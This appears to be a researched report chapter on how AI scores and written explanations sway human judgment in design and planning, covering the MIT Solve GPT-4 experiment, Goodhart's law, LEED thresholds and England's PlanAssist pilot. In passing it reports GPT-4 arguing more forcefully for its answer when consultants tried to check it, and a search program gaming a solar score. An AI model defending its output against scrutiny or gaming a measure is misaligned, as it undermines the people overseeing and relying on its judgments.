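### The MIT Solve experiment

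The most relevant evidence on written explanations comes from a contest for start-ups. Its evaluators judge unfinished ideas, much as people do in an early design review. MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds start-ups with a social purpose, received 531 entries for its 2024 health challenge. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues drew 48 of them at random and had 228 people decide which should go on to the next round. The 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students made 3,002 decisions.

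Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, in random order. In one, they saw no AI recommendation but could open an AI-written summary of the entry. In another, they saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail the entry on each of five criteria. In the third, they also saw GPT-4's reasons. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry.

MIT Solve's staff considered three of the criteria objective: whether the entry had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge question and used technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

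Evaluators who couldn't see GPT-4's recommendations made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% with the recommendation alone and 75% with reasons. The small difference between the last two figures hides a larger one on the subjective criteria:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement without seeing it | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
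| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

On objective criteria, the recommendation had a large effect and the reasons had no further effect. On subjective criteria, where people had mostly disagreed with GPT-4, the reasons led them to reject another 12% or so of the entries. In a design office, written reasons may therefore have the most influence on judgments of qualities such as character and atmosphere, where scores are hardest to test.

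Experts followed the rejections about as much as students did. By contrast, in a skin cancer diagnosis study described by Zewe (2026) in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts deferred to wrong AI advice and clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. Feedback may explain the difference, since clinicians often learn later whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody finds out for certain whether an application deserved a reviewer's time.

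### Did the AI improve the selections?

The researchers measured quality by having experts rate all 48 entries separately. They then checked whether the entries that evaluators passed had better ratings than those the evaluators rejected. The ratings are expert opinion and don't show which start-ups later succeeded.

All versions of the paper report that evaluators chose better with bare recommendations than without AI, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. They differ on whether evaluators who saw reasons did better than people working alone. In the 2024 working paper, evaluators with bare recommendations outperformed both other groups. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI groups outperformed people working alone. *AI explanations can weaken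 independent judgment*, an account by the technology firm Okoone of what seems to be a newer version, again reports an improvement only with bare recommendations, this time judged against four experts. An office can therefore be fairly confident that the reasons didn't help, but less confident about how much harm they did.

The conference version also states that AI made evaluators "19% more likely" to agree with its recommendations. This probably means 19 percentage points, because agreement in the working paper rose from 54% to at least 73%, a relative increase of about 35%.

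Some of the improvement may have come from evaluators becoming stricter. They passed 68% of entries on their own, 62% with recommendations and 57% with reasons. GPT-4 passed 42%, because the researchers had set its threshold to match the organisers' wish to reject more than half. Evaluators who become stricter usually raise the average rating of the entries they pass, even if they are no better at telling good entries from bad ones, because they first drop the weakest entries they used to pass.

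Strictness can also lead people to reject good ideas. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi describes entries that GPT-4 recommended rejecting but experts rated highly. Evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time, while those who also saw reasons for it did so only 40% of the time. He gave these figures in a podcast and didn't say how many entries they were based on, but they fit the conference version's warning that reasons may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. If the same thing happens in design reviews, an office that uses written critiques for its first cut could lose its most original schemes before anyone has developed them.

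### Why reasons persuade

The written reasons in this experiment may not show how the software reached its recommendations. GPT-4 wrote out some reasoning, summarised it and then produced a percentage, all as one continuous text. Lane and colleagues call the results plausible narratives rather than insights into the model's workings. According to the conference version, people followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and its judgments on different criteria were consistent with each other. But a single model had produced all five judgments, so their consistency was weak evidence that any of them was right. Similarly, if one model gives a façade low marks for rhythm, warmth and fit with the street, those marks may reflect three separate problems or a single bad impression.

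A recommendation can also be right for the wrong reasons. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that when the organization used an AI screener on its own challenges, staff agreed with the pass or fail decision in 70 of the 80 cases they audited. But in 53% of the cases where staff and the AI both rejected an entry, staff thought at least one of the AI's listed failure reasons was wrong. They judged 63% of its longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. A designer therefore can't tell whether a score is right just by judging one of the reasons given for it.

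In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. They followed it less readily when the explanation was extremely persuasive. A design office that removes persuasive language from its software's critiques may therefore not reduce their influence, and could even increase it.

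Explanations worked much better in an experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions on which the model was right 60% of the time.

| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
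|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But on visual puzzles, AI explanations didn't improve accuracy. When the AI was wrong, students who saw explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. The visual experiment used an older language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the quality of the explanations may partly explain why the results differed between the two tasks.

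Another likely cause is that a logic question contains everything the reader needs to check an argument about it. Some statements about a building can be checked just as directly. If the software reports that the bedroom window faces a wall two metres away, the architect can look at the plan. If it reports that the façade "lacks coherence", she has nothing to check the claim against and can only decide whether it sounds right.

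### Design teams that ranked first

For *Understanding How AI-Assisted Evaluation Influences Innovative Processes, Collaboration, and Creative Confidence*, Wang, Li and Zhu (2026) ran a workshop on services for space missions in which design students ranked their ideas before seeing any scores. Thirty undergraduates worked in six teams. Each team ranked three or four of its own concepts and wrote down its criteria and one unresolved trade-off. It then submitted the concepts to ProSight, a model that rates a design from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as creative divergence and aesthetic quality, and gives an overall score and short reasons. The teams recorded which of ProSight's points they accepted, partly accepted or rejected, explained why, and settled their final rankings.

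ProSight's rankings correlated with the teams' first rankings at 0.58 across all 22 concepts. For individual teams, the correlation ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, but each team ranked too few concepts for these figures to mean much. The paper marks one team's perfect match as highly significant, though two random rankings of three concepts would match one time in six.

The teams seldom changed their choices. In discussions afterwards, they described ProSight as a credible second opinion that raised criteria they had overlooked and helped them express concerns they already had. They also checked its suggestions against their own intentions and were sceptical of vague feedback. Their trust in AI rose only slightly, from 3.44 to 3.58 out of 5, while their ratings of teamwork fell from 4.40 to 3.78 and their creative confidence from 4.17 to 3.58.

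Wang and colleagues suggest that discussing the explanations made coordination harder when time was short. That is plausible, but the workshop had no control group. Students may feel less confident after any criticism, including a tutor's, or after an hour of defending a ranking to their teammates. Some may also have been tired. A comparison with teams that got the same comments from a tutor, and with teams that only had extra time to reconsider, would help separate these possible causes. The analysis also treats the students as 30 separate cases, although one bad argument could have lowered a whole team's ratings.

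Without a control group, it is also hard to say why the choices were so stable. Ranking the options before seeing the scores may have kept the scores from influencing the teams, but the teams might have kept their favourites anyway because they had invented them. Nobody measured whether the final choices were good, so the teams could have kept them out of either sound judgment or stubbornness.

An older experiment did measure performance, on engineering problems. Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale About the Impact of AI on Human Design Teams*, gave some teams a deep-learning assistant and changed the problem partway through. The assistant improved the early results of weak teams but hurt strong ones. It was far less capable than current models and helped produce designs rather than score them, so the result is mainly a reason to look at strong and weak designers separately.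 An office that averages their results could conclude that a score display has no effect when it is helping weak designers and distracting strong ones.

### Comparing ways to show a score

Any way of showing a score will influence people, and sometimes it should. On the visual puzzles, students working alone got 24.6% right, while those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what came with it. But a developer who wants a score to prevail should openly make it a default or binding score, so that people can argue with that decision, rather than display it prominently and call it advice. The options below are for scores meant to inform a judgment without replacing it.

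#### Judge first and see the score later

Letting designers form their own judgment before they see the score is the option with the most support, though the support is modest. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which human-AI teams did worse when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. In interviews, several of the MIT Solve evaluators also asked to form an opinion before seeing the recommendation.

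People who commit to a judgment first may then refuse to change it. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident switched to its answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident only 35.9%. Holding firm is sensible if confident people are usually right, but harmful otherwise. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made them more confident. An architect's first judgment should therefore be a private note that she can revise without embarrassment.

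#### Show ranges

Designers who see two schemes scored 71 and 68 may prefer the first. If they see ranges of 65–77 and 62–74 instead, the overlap suggests that the schemes may be equally good. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which information about uncertainty led to better decisions than a prediction alone. Showing probabilities also gave the highest accuracy on Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Probabilities didn't help on the logic questions, partly because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A model's stated confidence may be as wrong as its answer, so the range should come from the office's own tests of the score.

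#### Show criteria without a total

A total score includes a decision about how much each criterion matters. An architect who sees only that a layout scores 74 can't tell whether it is sunny but unprofitable or dark but profitable. Separate scores for each criterion show her that trade-off. The ProSight teams found the criteria useful, though they also saw a total.

No experiment described here compares displays with and without a total score. Given Dawes's findings on simple sums, an office that hides the total may lose the most accurate part of the system. It should keep the total for questions with a measurable outcome, such as sales, and leave it out where people still dispute the weights.

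#### Show reasons on request

Showing the reasons only when someone clicks a button would at least keep them from people who haven't formed a view. The MIT Solve results support showing recommendations alone over showing everyone the reasons too, but the researchers didn't test a button. They found that evaluators who had the reasons and clicked around an entry more were more likely to override a rejection on objective grounds. Reading closely may have helped them spot errors, or they may have read closely because they already disagreed.

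A request can also prompt the software to argue persuasively for its answer. Ferrazzi and Smith describe a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem (*AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*). When the consultants tried to check its output, GPT-4 produced more forceful arguments for its answer. The button should therefore bring up specific claims that the architect can check, such as a dimension or a marked spot on the plan, rather than open a chat. Okoone reports that the MIT Solve researchers also suggest testing displays that give reasons both for and against a proposal.

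#### Require a reason for agreeing as well

If reviewers must write a sentence to agree with a score as well as to disagree, following the score is no longer the easier option. The ProSight teams had to justify accepting a point as well as rejecting one, but they did many other things at the same time, so the workshop can't show whether this rule made a difference. Writing reasons takes time, and tired reviewers may paste in "agree with score". Asking them to name one feature of the drawing that supports their decision makes pasting harder. A default score should still stand if the architect's reason for agreeing with it is weak.

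### A sequence for a design review

Judging first is the backbone of the sequence below, and the other options fit around it. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, so an office should try it on a few projects before adopting it. For the Alkmaar layouts, it would run like this:

1. The software removes layouts that break a binding rule, and the architect sees the measured quantities, such as hours of sun. Guessing them first would waste her time.
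2. She studies the remaining layouts without rankings or ratings. She writes down her order of preference, her main reason and how sure she is. If several people are reviewing, each does this alone.
3. She sees the scores for each criterion, with ranges and the name of the group whose judgment each score is meant to match. A total appears only if the developer has already agreed the weights or tested the total against results.
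4. She marks the places where the scores and her notes differ by more than the range. For those, she opens the software's reasons and checks each claim against the drawings.
5. She looks again at one or two places where she and the software agree, and asks whether both relied on the same picture.
6. She makes her decision and writes one sentence for it, whether or not it follows the score. If the score is a default, a departure also needs a reason of the kind the developer has agreed to accept.

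Suppose a designer ranks the sunny layout first because children could play away from the cars, but a model judge rates the dense layout higher for "community". She reads the model's reasons and finds that it based the rating on a shared courtyard, which the plan shows is the turning area for delivery vans. She keeps her order and writes that down. If she had missed a real courtyard, she would have had a good reason to change her mind.

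For three layouts, this might take an hour. With thirty to review by Friday, she could write a one-line first judgment on each and do steps 4 and 5 only for the layouts near the cut-off and a few the software ranked last. The low-ranked ones are worth the time because the MIT Solve evaluators who read GPT-4's reasons rejected good entries they would otherwise have kept.

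## Keeping the score from replacing the brief

If an architect judges layouts before seeing their ranking, the ranking can't sway her choice among them, but scoring may already have shaped which layouts she is shown. At Alkmaar, the layouts came from a search for high scores. The client's brief, which states what a scheme is for, might ask for homes that families will enjoy, but the search optimized for profit and sunlight on roofs.

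A score that has passed its tests can still fail when people use it to guide design, because it was probably tested on designs that nobody had made to raise it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen in at least three ways. A search may pick designs whose scores are too high by luck, designers may raise a score on purpose without improving the design, or designers may come to want whatever the score counts. The remedies differ, so an office needs to know which problem it has.

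### Selecting on error

Suppose a score is made up of a design's true quality and an error:

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across all designs the errors cancel out, so the score looks fair. But a design usually reaches the top by being both good and lucky. Because quality and error vary equally here, each accounts on average for half of any score:

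expected quality = score / 2

| Designs compared | Winner's score | Winner's expected quality | Quality of the best design available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Searching more designs still finds better ones, but the winner's score is too high by 1.1 with ten designs and by 2.3 with a thousand. Even though nobody has cheated, the developer will be disappointed if he expects the winner to be as good as its score.

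With 100 designs, halving the measurement error raises the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to 2.2, nearly as much as generating ten times as many designs would.

More searching can also do harm if the score is less reliable for some designs than for others. Suppose 500 layouts are conventional, with a scoring error of 0.5, and another 500 are of an unusual type, with an error of 2. An unusual layout will almost always score highest, but its expected quality will be about 1.4, compared with 2.7 for the best-scoring conventional layout. The developer would have done better to leave the unusual layouts out or to mark their scores down heavily.

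### Gaming and value capture

Gaming a score means raising it on purpose without improving the design. The Alkmaar solar score is the average over all roofs in a layout. If ten roofs average 0.70, an architect could add five garages in full sun, each scoring 1.0, and raise the average to 0.80 without any home getting more sun. A search program would do the same if its rules let it add garages, though it has no intention to deceive.

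Value capture is harder to notice because the people involved believe in what they are doing. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people or groups whose values are subtle or still forming. They find a simpler version of those values in their surroundings, usually a number, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it. "The simplified version takes over," as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

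His main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. Administrators had to chase a higher rank because donations and applications depended on it, but they could do so without changing their own values. Many students came to want the highest-ranked school that would take them and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education.

After a year with the software, an architect may still say that she wants homes people enjoy, but check the solar score whenever someone asks whether a layout is good. Nguyen calls this application capture, because her stated value hasn't changed but the number has replaced her way of applying it. He doesn't object to using a number as a rough guide. Someone who counts steps to get healthier is still in charge if she asks after a few months whether she feels better, and stops counting if she doesn't.

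He argues that institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, so their numbers leave out local detail. The old English hide was the amount of land that would support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official but doesn't tell a farmer whether he can live on it. Floor area has the same weakness as a measure of housing. A council can add up square metres across a city, but a home of 70 square metres may or may not have room for a family's table.

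Nguyen accepts that shared targets can be worth this loss when many people have to act together, as they do to cut carbon emissions. An architect who had never thought about carbon may design better buildings once a carbon score makes her care about it. Nguyen's examples come mostly from universities, governments and fitness trackers, so they don't show how often designers experience this loss.

### LEED's thresholds

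Building certification offers some of the clearest evidence of designing to a score. LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), an American scheme, gives buildings points for green features and grants awards at fixed point totals. In *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014) counted the points of 5,238 new buildings under versions of the scheme that had a maximum of 69 points.

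| Award | Projects one point short | Projects exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Silver (33 points) | 66 | 494 |
| Gold (39 points) | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum (52 points) | 1 | 65 |

To estimate how many projects the thresholds had affected, the researchers removed the totals closest to each threshold, fitted a smooth curve to the rest and compared the curve with the actual counts. They concluded that 15–20% of the projects had earned more points than they would have without the thresholds. They found no such jump at 43 points, where there is no award.

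Matisoff and colleagues see this as partly beneficial. Tenants can't easily check how efficient a building is, so an owner who pays for better equipment may struggle to recover the cost through rent. An award makes the investment visible, and the next award gives the owner a reason to invest a little more. On this view, the building becomes greener even if the owner only wants the award.

That depends on what the last few points were for. LEED gives points for educational initiatives and a building's location as well as for energy-saving features. The counts also don't show whether an owner added points to reach 39 or stopped there when they would otherwise have gone further. In the researchers' economic model, a firm that has passed a threshold buys more green features only if they pay for themselves.

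Measured energy use gives the defence limited support. *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy? Yes, but…* (Newsham, Mancini and Birt, 2009) compared 100 certified buildings with the general stock of American commercial buildings. The certified buildings used 18–39% less energy per unit of floor area on average, but 28–35% of them used more than their conventional counterparts. Neither the certification level nor the number of energy points predicted measured energy use well. The physicist John Scofield then reanalysed the office buildings in the same data, giving large buildings more weight, and found no evidence that certification had lowered their combined energy use.

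A threshold raises standards only if the cheapest way to reach it is also a real improvement. LEED's thresholds clearly got owners to collect points, but the evidence that the extra points saved energy is weak. That evidence comes from early LEED buildings, and later versions may do better.

### Project Discover

The software for Autodesk's Toronto office also searched for high-scoring layouts, but people made many of the decisions before and after the search. The designers first decided that the office would have separate neighbourhoods for different teams, with meeting rooms and other shared spaces between them. The software could adjust 45 numbers, three for each of 15 neighbourhoods. In each set of three, two numbers set the neighbourhood's position and the third determined which edge its shared rooms would go along.

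It scored each layout on six goals:

- short walks to the colleagues and amenities people wanted nearby
- a match between each team's area and its preferred working conditions
- "buzz", meaning the amount and spread of busy areas
- few distractions at individual desks
- daylight
- views to the outside

Some of these goals can conflict, since a busy corridor adds buzz but distracts the people beside it. Nagy and colleagues didn't have to weight the goals in advance, because their search compared layouts on each goal separately instead of adding up a total score. It produced 10,000 layouts, in 100 generations of 100, in five days on one laptop.

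The team left beauty out of the search because they could not calculate it. After the search, people compared the types of layout, discussed the promising ones with those affected, and worked out the materials and details. Nagy and colleagues suggested that machine learning might one day score beauty. Model judges now give such scores, so design teams can choose whether to leave judgments of beauty to people.

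People also corrected a goal before the search could exploit it. Villaggi, Stoddart and colleagues (2018), in *Survey-Based Simulation of User Satisfaction for Generative Design in Architecture*, scored the staff's existing office on the six measures and asked several of the staff to rate it on the same ones. Five measures matched the ratings well, but the distraction measure didn't, because it ignored crowded spots and people walking past in view. Without the correction, the search could have favoured layouts with desks facing a busy route. All six measures matched after the revision, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team checked the revised measure against the same office where they had found the problem.

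The search also found features a designer might not have tried, such as back-alley connections between teams and unusual wall alignments that hid distractions.

Autodesk built the office and later recreated the method with its own commercial tools. Villaggi and colleagues planned to survey the staff again once they had moved in, but none of the six papers listed on Nagy and colleagues' project page evaluates the finished office. The closest is *Design Loop* (Villaggi, Stoddart and colleagues, 2020), which studies an exhibition hall for 7,000 visitors, designed with a similar method. The study used 16 cameras to compare actual crowds with simulated ones. The simulation relied on the organisers' guesses about how strongly each stand would attract people, and adjusting those guesses halved the gap between simulated and observed crowding.

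But the adjustment also cut the attraction of the food and drink stations, which the cameras didn't cover, by 89%. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the simulation had adapted to quirks in its data. They had not yet generated new layouts with the revised simulation. An organiser who did so without noticing the error might give the food stations too little space.

### A planner trained on two measures

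Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, gave software more of the layout work. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher reward. This one placed schools, clinics, offices, shops and parks in two Beijing communities of about four square kilometres each, Huilongguan and Dahongmen. The existing roads and housing stayed where they were. The program received its reward when it finished a plan:

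reward = α × service + ecology

To measure service, the program counts how many of five kinds of service (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) are within 500 metres of each residential block. A block with three of the five gets 0.6, and the plan's service score is the average over all blocks. The ecology score is the share of the residential area within 300 metres of a park or open space. The weight α sets how much service counts compared with ecology.

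Eight experienced planners worked on the same two communities, and the program beat all of them on both measures in both places. In Dahongmen, it beat the best planner's results by 13.6% on service and 15.4% on ecology. A planner took 50 to 100 minutes to produce a plan, while the program, after about two days of training on more than a million plans, took less than a second.

This is strong evidence that the program is better than planners at raising the two measures it was rewarded for, but not that its plans are better overall. To test that, Zheng and colleagues asked 100 designers with postgraduate training to choose between plans in ten pairs without knowing which came from the program. For Huilongguan, the program's plans won 340 of 500 votes, with about two-thirds of the lead coming from two of the five pairs. For Dahongmen, the votes split 251 to 249, despite the program's large gains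 there on service and ecology. The study did not ask residents.

The service measure has gaps that a search could exploit. It uses straight-line distance, so a school on the far side of a railway counts as nearby. A clinic counts in full at 499 metres and not at all at 501, regardless of how many patients it can treat. A program that practises on a million plans has many chances to benefit from such gaps, though this one may not have done so.

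Most of the experiments also left out land ownership, rights of way, segregation, gentrification and hundreds of practical rules, such as making a school site wide enough for a playground. Zheng and colleagues reply that the program can handle such rules and political realities, and report that it can follow the practical rules without losing efficiency. Their reply is convincing for rules like the one about school sites, but gentrification is harder to turn into a rule because someone first has to decide who should be able to afford to stay.

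People still shaped the plans by setting the number and minimum size of facilities, the order in which the program placed them, and α. One plan, with more facilities and an α of 2, scored 0.71 on service and 0.60 on ecology. Another, with more parks and an α of 0.5, scored 0.43 on service and 0.89 on ecology. People also chose between such plans.

In a version meant for collaboration, planners also mark a centre or an axis on the map, and they adjust the finished plan. But the program receives this idea as another number, which for a centre is the share of land blocks within 100 metres that have the intended use. A planner who imagines a lively square may therefore get a cluster of recreation buildings, and she can tell whether it would work as a square only by looking at the plan.

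The researchers call the program an assistant and have published its code and data. Reinforcement learning has since been used for related tasks, including drawing US school districts to shorten journeys and balance the use of schools.

### Safeguards and their costs

One safeguard is to keep some criteria out of the search, as Project Discover did with beauty. At Alkmaar, the developer could leave road safety out of the software and have a traffic engineer judge the highest-scoring layouts. The search then couldn't exploit a weakness in a safety score, but it also wouldn't favor safer roads, so every layout that reaches the engineer may be unsafe. People applying for planning permission are still entitled to know what the council will judge, including any criteria left out of the software.

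With a varied shortlist, at least one layout is more likely to do well on criteria the software left out. If road safety is unrelated to the scores, the top-scoring layout will be about average for safety, while the safest of five will be about 1.2 standard deviations better than average. Five small variations on one plan won't give that benefit. For this reason, Nagy and colleagues grouped their 10,000 layouts by type and looked for different ways of reaching similar scores. However, someone has to study the extra layouts, and some will score lower than the top one.

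The developer could also require a minimum score and stop rewarding anything above it. In the example where quality and error vary equally, about one design in six scores at least 1.4. Those designs have an average quality of 1.1, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer out of 1,000. Giving up half the quality is a mistake if the score covers everything the client wants, but it can be worthwhile if the architect uses the freedom to fix the access road. Experience with LEED suggests that designs will cluster just above the minimum, so the developer should set it where a bare pass is good enough. Such a minimum is easy to set for the width of a stair but hard to set for energy use, because every further saving is useful.

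Letting designers revise the measures is the most direct protection against value capture, because it makes them ask whether the score still serves the brief. Mao, Rafner and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Intelligence Approach to Training Generative Design Assistants*, tried this in one-hour sessions with eight architects. Each architect marked what they liked or disliked in an office layout and picked a reason, such as wanting two rooms close together. The software turned the reason into a goal for the next round.

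Revising goals takes time, and the goals can contradict each other, as one architect noticed about his own. The software scored each goal from 0 to 1 and multiplied the scores, so a contradiction could sharply lower the total. Four goals at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give about 0.07. The total also falls as goals are added (ten goals at 0.9 give 0.35), so an office can't compare totals between rounds. Mao and colleagues had no comparison group, and they told the architects to train the software rather than to aim for the best design. The study shows that architects can revise goals this way, but not that their buildings would be better.

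A designer could also keep changing the measures until her favourite wins, so the office should revise them before anyone sees the ranking or wait until the next project. It might reread the brief after every few projects, look at the layouts that won, and ask the clients whether they got what they wanted.

Finally, the developer can test the winning design with an independent method before committing to it. In the selection example, a second score with its own unrelated error would give the best of 1,000 designs about 2.3 instead of 4.6. A drop of that size is expected and isn't a sign that somebody cheated. The second test needs a different source of information, such as a physical model, a site measurement or a panel of residents who haven't seen the score. This costs money and may delay the project. It also works only while the team isn't designing for it, so the developer will need another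 test if the architect redraws the layout until it passes this one.

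## A working case: AI recommendations on planning applications in England

In England, homeowners need permission from the local council for many extensions and loft conversions. A council planning officer checks each application against national and local policy, considers the neighbours' comments and writes a report. In May 2026, three councils began testing software that drafts this report and recommends a decision. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty are building the software, now called PlanAssist and originally Augmented Planning Decisions, with the UK government.

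The developer at Alkmaar was choosing for his own project, so he could give a score as much authority as he liked. But a council decides for people who never chose the software, including the neighbours.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a family in Barnet, in north London, applies to build an extension behind their house. Planners call this a householder application, because the work alters a single home. *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, by two Faculty directors (Maltby and Leow, 2026), describes how a team of AI agents would process it. The agents first check the details the family submitted and compare them with local maps. If the drawings leave out an oak at the end of the garden, and the council's map shows that a tree preservation order protects it, the software should flag the tree.

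Next, the software looks for the policies that apply, such as a limit on how far an extension may project, and makes a first assessment of whether the design complies. According to DeepMind's Larter and Thacker (2026) in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, the software gives exact citations for the officer to verify. It also summarises the comments from neighbours and from bodies the council has consulted. Finally, it drafts the report, with reasons and proposed conditions, and recommends that the officer accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it. Here it might recommend acceptance on condition that the builders protect the oak's roots.

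The officer can open each part of the analysis to see what information it used, and can add to, amend or overrule the recommendation. Larter and Thacker say she reviews every line. Suppose she visits the site and sees that the extension would darken a neighbour's kitchen window, which the drawings don't show. Because the software lacked this fact, she could reasonably overrule its recommendation and refuse the application or ask for a shallower extension.

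The software records its work at every step, which should help a council find out, for example, whether the software missed a policy or misread it. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not show how the model reached its answer. To check the officer's part as well, the council would need to keep a record of her changes to the draft and her reasons for them.

### Contract and timetable

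The government opened the competition in November 2025, according to *Building better planning*, a page from its Incubator for AI. Thirty-five suppliers applied and five made the shortlist. Each shortlisted supplier had about two weeks to build a working prototype without pay. Google Cloud won the contract on 5 February 2026, with DeepMind and Faculty as partners.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the competition for the contract on behalf of the housing ministry (MHCLG). Its award notice, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), lists the price as £6,906,513 without value added tax and £8,287,815.60 with it. News reports use the first figure, given as £6.9 million, and the government uses the second, given as £8.2 million. The contract is due to run until May 2028, with a possible extra year.

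Testing began in early May with Barnet, Camden and Dorset. In June, the ministry planned to decide by the end of the summer whether to add nine more councils for a year. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) said that any wider rollout would depend on the evidence from the tests. At the end of October, the government announced a larger expansion, to 15 councils in total, including Westminster and Lambeth. Osley's *AI planning tool had ‘personality’ bent on rejecting applications* (2026), in the *Camden New Journal*, reports that the government also promised to offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027.

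### What the 58% saving measures

The main result announced in October was a 58% time saving. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) gives DeepMind's version, that PlanAssist reduces householder assessment times "by up to 58%". Osley reports the government's version, that the tool cut officers' time on key tasks by 58%.

These claims are different. "Up to" usually describes the best result, which might come from one council or one kind of task, while a plain 58% sounds like an average. The claims also differ in whether the saving applies to key tasks or to the whole assessment. Suppose an officer spends five hours on an extension, three on the key tasks and two on the site visit, phone calls and final decision. A 58% saving on the three hours is about 1 hour 45 minutes, or 35% of the total.

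Neither Osley nor Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, reports which tasks the figure covers, how many applications the officers timed or what the comparison was. Blake adds that nobody has independently verified the figure's source and scope. The comparison could make a big difference, because officers might have timed similar applications with and without the tool or estimated how long the work used to take. A fair test would randomly assign similar applications to be processed with or without the tool and include the time officers spend correcting the drafts.

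Replying to a Freedom of Information request in October, Camden council said that its officers had not used PlanAssist on any live Camden applications. It had supplied roughly 100 of its recently decided householder cases to help the developers. It expected to use the tool on live applications in a later phase, but no one had set a date.

Anything Camden had contributed to the 58% by then must therefore have come from something other than its live applications. Its officers may have timed themselves on decided cases, and Barnet or Dorset may have used the tool on live ones. Starting with decided cases is sensible because a wrong recommendation can't hurt anyone. But they leave out some of the work, such as calls from the applicant, and an officer may check a draft less carefully when her decision won't take effect. When the government promised the tool to every council, at least one of its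 three test councils had not yet used it on a real decision.

The government's main target uses a different measure again, processing time, which it aims to cut from eight weeks to four for a householder application. In the award notice, DSIT excluded delays that software can't affect, such as site visits, replies from outside bodies and the 21-day public consultation. If the eight weeks include the consultation, reaching four would mean cutting the other five weeks to one. If both figures leave it out, the family in Barnet would wait about seven weeks instead of eleven. Councils could avoid the confusion by reporting the time from application to decision, which is what the family cares about.

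### Accuracy, agreement and overrides

Neither the government nor its partners appear to have published how often PlanAssist's recommendations are correct, or how often officers agree with them or overrule them. Without those figures, a council can't tell whether officers have saved time by using a good draft or by checking less.

The government did ask for some of this information when it chose a supplier. Hall (2025), in *Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) Solution Procurement*, the invitation to tender, gave the shortlisted companies 60 cases with known decisions and told them to run at least ten. They had to report four things:

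- how many cases the software failed to finish
- how many of its decisions matched the real ones
- how many matched for the right reasons
- how often it wrongly recommended approval, which the tender calls a "critical error"

Officials then added three cases at the live demonstration. Councils had decided these cases but not yet published the decisions, so the software couldn't have found the answers online. The demonstration and the results presented there counted for 40% of the marks, twice as much as price.

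The test was well designed in some respects, because it counted false approvals separately and checked the reasons as well as the answers. But it was very small, and software that got all ten cases right could still be wrong on about a quarter of all applications. Even the full 60 cases would reveal little about false approvals. If 12 of them were refusals and the software approved none of those, its true false-approval rate could still be as high as 22%.

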